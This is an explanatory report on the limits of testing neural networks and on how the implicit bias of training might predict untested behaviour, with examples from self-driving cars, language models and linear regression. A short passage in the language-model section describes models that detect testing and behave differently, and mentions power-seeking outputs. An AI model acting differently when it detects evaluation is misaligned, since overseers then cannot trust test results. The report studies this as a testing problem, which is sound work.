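# Predicting how neural networks behave in untested situations from their implicit bias

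## Why testing leaves most operating situations uncovered

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a camera image or a passage of text, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear operation, such as setting negative values to zero. The last layer gives the output, such as a label, a steering angle or a probability for the next word. Engineers start with random parameter values and adjust them by training.

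Training needs examples (the training data), usually inputs paired with the outputs that they should produce. It also needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little the other way:

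new *w* = old *w* − η × (gradient of the loss at old *w*)

Here *w* stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. After training, the engineers run the network on test data (examples they held out) and record how often it is right.

That test score is a guide to later use only if the test inputs and the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible input is. The error rate on the test inputs then estimates the error rate in use. Inputs from the distribution of the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. An operating situation is a combination of conditions and inputs that a system may meet in use. It can be in-distribution or out-of-distribution, and engineers may or may not have tested it.

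Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. A function that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolator. Many interpolators usually exist for the same data, and they differ on other inputs, but each training run produces only one function. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to produce some interpolators rather than others, even though no term in the loss explicitly favours them. Implicit bias and explicit penalties, such as a loss term that grows with the size of the parameters, are both kinds of inductive bias. Inductive bias covers everything besides the data that favours one learned function over another, including the architecture (the layout of the layers) and the optimiser (the exact rule for updating the parameters).

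### The argument in six premises

If researchers knew the implicit bias of a training procedure well enough, they could in principle work out what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. The hope rests on six premises:

1. *Testing is incomplete.* Engineers cannot try more than a small part of the situations that a system may meet.
2. *The data do not settle the rest.* Functions that agree on all the training examples can still differ in untested situations.
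3. *Training selects systematically.* The procedure does not pick among those functions at random, but favours some kinds over others.
4. *Theory describes the selected function.* Researchers can state what the favoured function is, precisely enough to calculate its outputs on new inputs.
5. *The selection is stable.* Repeating the training with a different random start, or with small changes of method, gives a function that behaves in much the same way.
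6. *The results carry over to deployed systems.* What holds for the simplified networks of the theory also holds for the large ones that people use.

This report discusses the incompleteness of testing first because its other points would lose most of their practical interest if engineers could test a network in every situation and look up how it behaved.

### What a clean test record proves

Incomplete testing is still informative, and statistics gives an exact account of how informative. Suppose that a system fails with an unknown probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now ask which values of *p* would make a clean record surprising, with "surprising" meaning a chance of 5% or less. The borderline value satisfies

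(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a thousand trials without a failure, the strongest claim we can make at that confidence level is that the failure rate is at most about three in a thousand.

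The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test.

The rule requires a lot of testing for a very safe system. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock published by the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Substituting that rate for *p* gives *n* ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

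That calculation is the easier case because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough for some 96 deaths to occur, to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%. If cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer would take about 11 billion miles (at 95% confidence, and with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference). If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. More frequent events can be studied in far fewer miles. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Road testing can therefore settle a good deal about ordinary crashes without establishing how often the cars cause deaths.

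There are also too many possible situations to test them all. If twenty conditions might affect a driving system, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the speed of the car ahead, and each can take only five values, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. A computer running one test per millisecond would need about 3,000 years to test them all, and each further condition would multiply that time by five. Real conditions are mostly continuous, so allowing only five values for each undercounts the possible situations.

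The rule of three still holds despite this explosion in the number of combinations, because the bound depends on the number of trials and not on the number of cases they are drawn from. For the same reason, a pollster can sample a large country about as easily as a small one. If a million tests drawn at random from the 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations all pass, the failing share is limited to about three in a million, which is still about 286 million combinations. The system could fail in every one of those and still pass the million tests, and the testers would not know which ones they were. A failure rate is an average over all the combinations, so it is of very little use to someone who wants to know what the system does in a particular untested situation.

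### When the distribution changes

The average failure rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. If situation *i* occurs with probability *P*ᵢ during testing, and the system fails there with probability *f*ᵢ, then the failure rate that testing estimates is the sum of *P*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ over all situations. In use, the situations may occur with different probabilities, *Q*ᵢ, and the failure rate is then the sum of *Q*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ. For example, suppose a system always fails in a situation that occurs once in a million test trials. This fault adds one in a million to the failure rate, and a tester who runs a hundred thousand trials will probably miss it. If the same system is then used where that situation occurs once in a thousand trials, the fault adds one in a thousand to the failure rate.

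A weaker guarantee holds if the change is limited. When no situation is more than *K* times as frequent in use as it was in testing, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of *K*, and the bound becomes 3*K*/*n*. If a situation never occurred under the test conditions, no such *K* exists and the bound no longer applies. Retraining the system also invalidates the bound, because the clean trials tested a different function. The trials may also not be independent. For example, ten thousand frames from one sunny afternoon's drive contain much less evidence than ten thousand frames from separate drives.

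Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to compare with the RAND figures. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. By its own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of the American car insurers, independently studied about 50 million of these miles and also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

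The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not meet RAND's condition that the miles be free of deaths. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Regardless of fault, even one death in 271.3 million miles would put the 95% upper bound at about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human figure of 1.09 (itself a rate for all roads and for 2013). The count for the whole distance may be higher, since the federal data in the Arizona report cover only June 2025 to May 2026, and each further death would raise the bound. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately.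 The software has also changed over those years, so the miles are not repeated trials of one system. The evidence on injuries is still strong, but injuries are more frequent than deaths.

Waymo's freeway record shows more clearly how a good average can coexist with poor performance in one situation. Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped in May 2026 over trouble at construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from freeways. The department cited three robotaxis that had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 and another that had tried to pass police cars slowing traffic; both incidents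 came after the company had made corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Meanwhile, the fleet's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The average can improve despite such failures because closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of the miles, and hundreds of millions of miles driven elsewhere provide hardly any evidence of how a car will behave there.

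### Choosing the tests instead of waiting for them

In scenario-based testing, engineers stage hard situations instead of waiting for them to come along. They describe a kind of event, such as a car cutting in ahead, set ranges for the speed, distance and weather, and then run particular cases from those ranges on a test track or in a simulator. The car industry prefers this method to driving more miles, and it finds faults that would take years to appear in random driving.

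It is less clear whether scenario-based testing can also show that a system is safe. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that the method has no agreed rule for when to stop testing. Testers can measure coverage, the share of a list of scenarios that they have run, but the list depends on how someone divided continuous quantities into steps. Even full coverage does not give a failure rate. To calculate one, testers would need the probability of failure within each class of scenario and the frequency of each class in real use (the operational profile), which keeps changing with roadworks and new roads.

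Nor does finding more faults always make a system safer. Zhao and colleagues recall an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were of a kind that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove many such faults with little benefit to anyone. Their simplest model makes the trade-off exact. Let a system have one fault, which causes failure in a share *q* of real situations, and suppose that the engineers repair it completely if any test reveals it. After *t* random tests the fault is still there with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ, and the expected failure rate is

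*q* × (1 − *q*)ᵗ

If each staged test instead reveals the fault with probability *d*, the expected rate is *q* × (1 − *d*)ᵗ. Staged testing therefore lowers the expected rate more than random testing exactly when *d* is larger than *q*. With *q* at one in 10,000 and 10,000 tests, random testing lowers the expected rate from 10⁻⁴ to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Staged tests that reveal the fault once in 1,000 tries lower it to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. If they reveal it only once in 100,000 tries, because the engineers were looking in the wrong place, the rate barely falls. The benefit of staging therefore depends on guessing well where the system is weak. This is hard for a learned function, which has no written design to inspect, but a theory of what training selects might improve the guess.

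Simulation allows many more tests, but the simulator may not match the world. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on real roads. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between failure rates estimated in simulation and on the road into three parts: the sampling error of the simulation, the sampling error of the road test, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in the two settings. More runs reduce the sampling errors but not the bias.

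In a worked example with invented numbers, a road test gives 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%) and a simulator gives 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but these data give only about 83%. Near-misses are frequent enough for this check, but when failures are very rare, the road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that also shows none will pass whether or not it is faithful.

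### Bringing in evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation assumes we know nothing about the vehicle, which seems too strict, because engineers know something about a system before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and revising it using the test results. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify an exact shape.

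Conservative Bayesian inference is a way round this. In the version of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that are open to defence, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit these beliefs. The method searches through all of them for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, and reports that conclusion. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than ε, and that *n* miles have passed without a failure. The worst prior then puts all of the favourable probability θ exactly at ε and all of the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in the claim:

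θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. RAND's classical figure of 275 million lies between the two, so strong prior evidence can cut the testing by three quarters, while weak prior evidence can make the classical figure too optimistic. However many miles the car drives without a death, the assessor cannot support a claim stronger than ε, because the stated prior beliefs give no basis for one.

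The same method can estimate how much more testing a car needs after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and then moves to another city or gets new software. How much the earlier miles count depends on how confident the assessor is that the new arrangement is no more dangerous than the old. If the assessor is certain, they count in full and the car needs no more. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required.

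The assessment therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues, in the same 2020 paper, look for it mainly outside the neural network, in simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They observe that engineers lack the ability to prove the design of the learned parts correct. Knowledge of implicit bias might fill this gap. If theory could show that a given kind of training yields functions that behave acceptably in some class of untested situations, an assessor could count that as evidence before the car drives its first mile. The theory would have to apply to the network being assessed, because a prior confidence of 90% based on a theorem about the wrong sort of network would be false confidence, and an assessor could not detect the error from the formula.

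### Rare outputs of language models

Language models, which continue a text word by word, can face even more situations than cars. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. If a developer tries a thousand prompts and gets no harmful answers, they can claim, by the rule of three, that the rate of harmful answers is at most three in a thousand. But a public service may receive a million prompts in a short time, and at that rate up to 3,000 of the answers could be harmful.

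Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small sample than the rule of three allows, since that rule uses only passes and failures. A language model chooses its words by probability, so each prompt has a definite chance of producing a given harmful output, even if that output did not appear in testing. The researchers estimated this chance for every prompt in a sample and looked at the largest values. The largest value tends to be higher in a bigger sample, and they found that it grows in a regular way with the number of prompts. By fitting that growth with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they could forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in samples up to a thousand times larger than the one they had tested. The behaviours they studied included giving help with dangerous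 chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

This improves on counting failures because it uses prompts on which the model nearly failed. It works for behaviours that the testers have thought of and can define. It also requires deployment prompts to come from the same distribution as the sample, which isn't the case when users deliberately search for a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

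Test results are even weaker evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it does in use. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the model detects those too, and its behaviour when it detects no test remains unmeasured.

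## Why fitting the training data does not settle the rest

The second premise is that the training data leave a network's behaviour elsewhere open. For functions in general, the proof takes a few lines. Let *f* be any function that fits the training examples at the inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and define

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *c* × |*x* − *x*₁|² × |*x* − *x*₂|² × … × |*x* − *x*ₙ|²

where |*x* − *x*ᵢ| is the distance between two inputs and *c* is any number. At each training input one of the factors is zero, so *g* equals *f* there. At any other input the product is positive, and a suitable *c* gives *g* whatever value one likes. So for any finite set of training inputs, infinitely many functions agree on all of them and differ arbitrarily elsewhere. Held-out test data don't change this, because the test inputs can go into the product too.

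The function *g* looks contrived, but familiar functions can do the same. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, state the argument for a whole interval: infinitely many processes agree on it to within any fixed tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Their example pairs the sine function with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial,

*x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

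Between −π and π, the polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9! (where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on) never differs from sin x by more than about 0.007. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. At 3π the sine is 0 again and the polynomial is about 796.

The researchers trained a network with five hidden layers on sine values from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π. Its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the sine inside the training interval and 155.9% outside, where its curve levelled off. An otherwise identical network that received sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs, instead of *x*, had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the interval. Those inputs nearly give the network the answer, because they supply the assumption that the function repeats, which data from a single period cannot establish. When the researchers trained the network that received only *x* on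 values of the polynomial instead, it also failed to continue the polynomial outside the interval, with an error of 100.5%.

With exact data, a careful observer could still use the gap of 0.007 to tell the sine from this particular polynomial. Noise takes that option away. If each of *n* labels carries random (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square gap between the two candidates is ε, then Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on the data can guarantee the right choice with a probability above

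Φ(√*n* × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 if the inputs are spread evenly. With 1,000 examples and σ = 0.1 the limit is about 59%, hardly better than tossing a coin, and reaching 95% would take at least 51,000 examples. A longer Taylor polynomial lies closer still to the sine, so any amount of noisy data leaves some polynomial that it cannot rule out.

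### Networks that memorise random labels

The architecture of an overparameterised network does not rule out most of these rival functions, so a good fit settles no more than the general argument suggests. As a model grows, it reaches the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit every training example exactly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each.

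The theorem's construction maps each input to a different number and sorts the inputs by that number. It gives each input one hidden unit, which outputs zero until the number passes a threshold just below that input's own. The lowest input activates only one unit, so that unit's weight can be set to produce the right label. The next input activates one more unit, whose weight can be set to correct the remaining error, and the same step works for every later input. Two more weights are enough to fit one more input with any label. A network only slightly larger than the theorem requires can therefore fit all the training data and still give any chosen output at a new input.

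Gradient descent might never find such weights. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a ship or a frog. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained with the same settings as before. Two of the networks were small versions of the image architectures Inception and AlexNet, and two were plain networks with hidden layers of 512 units. For data of this size the theorem requires about 102,000 weights, and all four networks had more than ten times as many. The table gives the results of training without explicit penalties or similar aids.

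| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They fitted the random labels almost as well, although those labels had no relation to the photographs, and their test accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones. The networks could fit random labels even when pure noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned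 95.2% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%.

### What the experiment refuted

Classical learning theory explains good test scores by capacity, which measures how flexibly a set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability the training error and the true error are close for every function in the set at once. This property, called uniform convergence, lets engineers trust a low training error no matter how the learner arrived at its function.

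A bound on the gap between training and test error that uses capacity alone depends on the network, the inputs and the number of examples, so it is the same for true labels as for random ones. On random labels, Inception had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least about 90 percentage points. Such a bound can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels. Counting only the functions that gradient descent can reach doesn't help, because they include the ones that memorise random labels. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the smaller gap either, because Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, and still 85.75% without them.

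The theorems still hold. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that small capacity is a condition for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data. A learner without that guarantee may still do well on the distributions it actually encounters. The experiment refuted only the inference that a network will generalise badly because it could memorise anything.

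Uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation even when the set of functions is restricted to those that gradient descent picks for the distribution at hand. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed overparameterised linear classifiers and wide networks for which every function in this set has a true error of at most some small ε. The tightest uniform bound on the gap between training and true error is still about 1 − ε or worse, which is practically no bound at all.

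For the bound to be this large, some function in the set must have an error on the training sample that differs from its true error by nearly 1. Its true error is tiny, so it must get nearly every example in that sample wrong. This can happen because the functions, though right almost everywhere, have small pockets of error, and too often the pockets of some function in the set cover nearly all the examples in the sample. Gradient descent would not produce that function from that sample, but a uniform convergence bound has to cover that combination anyway.

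Nagarajan and Kolter also measured existing bounds on networks that were trained to read handwritten digits, with the weights updated after each example. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter's proofs concern constructed cases, and uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty. The proofs also do not contradict the classical result that learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that this classical result does not settle what happens with one algorithm on one distribution.

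### Why more parameters can reduce the error

In the classical picture, test error falls as a model grows, because the model can express more of the pattern, and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. Past the interpolation threshold, test error often falls again, a phenomenon called double descent. It can occur even in linear regression.

Linear regression predicts a label from a weighted sum of *d* features, with weights fitted to *n* examples. When *d* is well below *n*, the weights cannot fit the noise in every label, and much of it averages out. When *d* equals *n*, normally only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it has to reproduce all the noise, however far that moves the weights. Suppose there is one example with one feature, whose value is 0.01, and its label is wrong by 0.1. To fit that label, the weight must be off by 10, because 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the prediction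 for a new input with a feature value of 1 will also be off by 10.

If we add a second feature, with the value 1 for that example, many pairs of weights fit the training data exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, fits the noise almost entirely through the second weight, which needs to be off by only 0.1. At a new input where both features equal 1, the error drops from 10 to about 0.1.

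For independent, normally distributed features and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error that comes from the noise is

σ² × *d* / (*n* − *d* − 1) below the threshold, and σ² × *n* / (*d* − *n* − 1) above it

if the fit above the threshold is the minimum-norm one. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, this comes to about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90 and 98 for 98. It has no finite value from 99 to 101, and then falls to about 11 for 110 features, 1 for 200 and 0.1 for 1,000. Noise is only part of the error, though. The examples say nothing about some directions among the features, and whatever the true weights do there, the minimum-norm solution misses. Whether the second descent goes lower than the first therefore depends on how useful the extra features are. It also depends on which exact fit the learner chooses, since with 1,000 features there are other exact fits whose predictions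 are as bad as one likes.

Sterkenburg and colleagues cite an objection by Curth and colleagues that, for several older methods, the double descent curve becomes the classical U-shaped curve when error is plotted against a better measure of capacity than the raw parameter count. The objection does not cover deep networks.

### The case that none of this is mysterious

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that neither memorisation nor double descent is special to neural networks, and that long-standing theory covers both. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of *x*. Because of this penalty, the polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. He also reproduces the CIFAR-10 results for partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts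 from the similarity between inputs. In his account, good generalisation needs only a flexible set of functions and a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit.

The theory he has in mind gives each function *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

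If *P*(*h*) halves with every extra bit needed to describe *h*, functions with short descriptions get tight bounds. Unlike capacity bounds, these bounds distinguish random labels from true ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them cannot have a shorter description. The square root then exceeds 1, so the bound places no limit on the error, as it should be for random labels. For true labels the description can be much shorter. Wilson cites a bound from related theory that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

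Wilson's examples do seem to show that neural networks are not the only models that behave this way. Whether he has explained why they succeed is more contentious. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the length of a description depends on the language chosen for it, and that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are short in that language. That condition is an assumption about the problem, and calling it simplicity does not justify it. Even if Wilson is right, the bound covers only the average error on the training distribution, so it has the same limits as a test score for predicting untested behaviour.

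### No free lunch, and the reply

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, no learner beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. If three untested inputs each have a true label of 0 or 1, there are eight possible combinations of labels, all compatible with the training data. Whatever three predictions a learner makes, it gets an average of 1.5 right over the eight combinations. For any number of such inputs, the average is half. The indistinguishability argument shows that every learner fails on some problems. Under equal weighting, these failures exactly cancel any advantage it has elsewhere. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts Tom Mitchell's proof that a learner without one cannot do better than memorising its examples.

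The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to put 1,000 inputs into two classes, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. A uniform draw would almost always give patternless labels, as in the random-label experiment, where nobody expects a network to generalise. Wilson argues that both real data and neural networks favour functions that a short computer program can produce, and he uses this to explain why a single architecture, the transformer, now works on so many kinds of data.

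This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not resolve the sine example. The sine and the Taylor polynomial are both smooth and easy to write down, so a general preference for simple functions does not determine which to choose. Aguilar and colleagues note that their argument needs only two plausible candidates and does not average over all functions. Choosing between the sine and the polynomial requires data from outside the interval or an assumption about how the function continues there.

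## How the training algorithm chooses among solutions that fit

The third premise is that training selects systematically among the functions that fit the data. For gradient descent on linear regression, a short proof shows exactly which function it selects.

### The minimum-norm solution

Write *w* · *x* for the weighted sum of features that a linear model predicts, and let the loss be half the squared error, added up over the *n* examples. Its gradient is

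(*w* · *x*₁ − *y*₁) *x*₁ + … + (*w* · *x*ₙ − *y*ₙ) *x*ₙ

where *y*ᵢ is the label of input *x*ᵢ. This is a combination of the training inputs, so each step adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of the training inputs throughout.

Suppose that training ends at an interpolator *w*, and let *v* be any other interpolator. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so the difference *u* = *v* − *w* satisfies *u* · *x*ᵢ = 0 for every *i*. Since *w* is a combination of the *x*ᵢ, *u* · *w* is also 0, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

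|*v*|² = |*w*|² + |*u*|²

Every other interpolator is therefore larger, so gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution.

Suppose a model is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5. The weights fit it whenever *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time, and approaches (1, 2). At the untested input (2, −1), the trained model predicts 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, which anyone who knows the rule can work out before training.

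The result depends on the starting weights. The untested input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input (1, 2), so no training step changes the prediction there. If the weights start at (2, −1) instead of zero, they end at (3, 1), which also fits the training example but predicts 5 at the untested input, as the starting weights did. In general, gradient descent on linear regression ends at whichever exact fit is closest to the starting weights.

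### Other update rules reach other solutions

The sum of squares is only one way to measure the size of the weights. Two other common measures pick out different interpolators of the same example:

| Measure that is smallest | Weights | Prediction at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (Euclidean, or L2, norm) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| Largest absolute value (L∞ norm) | (5/3, 5/3) | about 1.67 |

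Starting from zero, simple algorithms reach the other two solutions. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, which is always the second one here, so it ends at (0, 2.5). Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so the two weights stay equal and end at (5/3, 5/3) if the steps shrink towards the end.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In this example the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so the division cancels the factor of two. Adam therefore follows the same path as sign descent, apart from the effect of the tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero. With several training examples, the ratio between the gradients changes during training, so this argument no longer applies.

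Mirror descent lets an engineer choose the measure. It applies each step to the slopes of a chosen function Ψ of the weights (the potential) instead of to the weights. The slopes then remain a combination of the training inputs, which is the condition for Ψ to be as small as the data allow. If Ψ is the sum of the tenth powers of the weights, the weights in the example are about (1.58, 1.71), and the prediction at (2, −1) is about 1.46.

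No potential is obviously best. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) cites experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a network of 11 million weights. The tenth-power version had the best test accuracy, ahead of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each gradient from a few examples), while a version based on absolute values did worse. The paper's own theorems cover linear regression with random Gaussian features, where the potential with the lowest error depends on the distribution of the true weights, which an engineer seldom knows.

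### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a different loss. For labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−*y* *w* · *x*)), which approaches zero but never reaches it as the score *w* · *x* grows in the direction of the correct label. The data are called separable if some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow forever during training and only their direction can converge.

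Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction does settle, and found its limit. After *t* steps the weights are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* × ln *t* + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where *ŵ* is the smallest vector, in sum of squares, with *y*ᵢ *ŵ* · *x*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares its role in classification to that of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

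This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a score of 10 contributes about e⁻¹⁰ to the gradient, and one with a score of 12 contributes about e⁻¹², or about a seventh as much. Once the weights have tripled, the scores are 30 and 36, and the first example contributes about 400 times as much as the second. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough, so this result is more stable than the one for regression.

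Training approaches this limit very slowly, though. The distance from the limiting direction typically shrinks like 1/ln *t*, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw similarly slow improvement in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the validation error (on held-out images) from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 over the same period, because larger weights make the network's wrong predictions more confident. Stopping training based on the validation loss alone would have missed the reduction in error.

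Small changes to the set-up change the limit. If an intercept, a constant that the model adds to every score, is trained as an extra feature, it counts towards the size of the weights, and the boundary then differs from the standard maximum-margin one. The tail of the loss also affects the limit. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence to the maximum margin for a large family of losses and for linear networks of any depth, but shows that it fails for losses with heavier tails.

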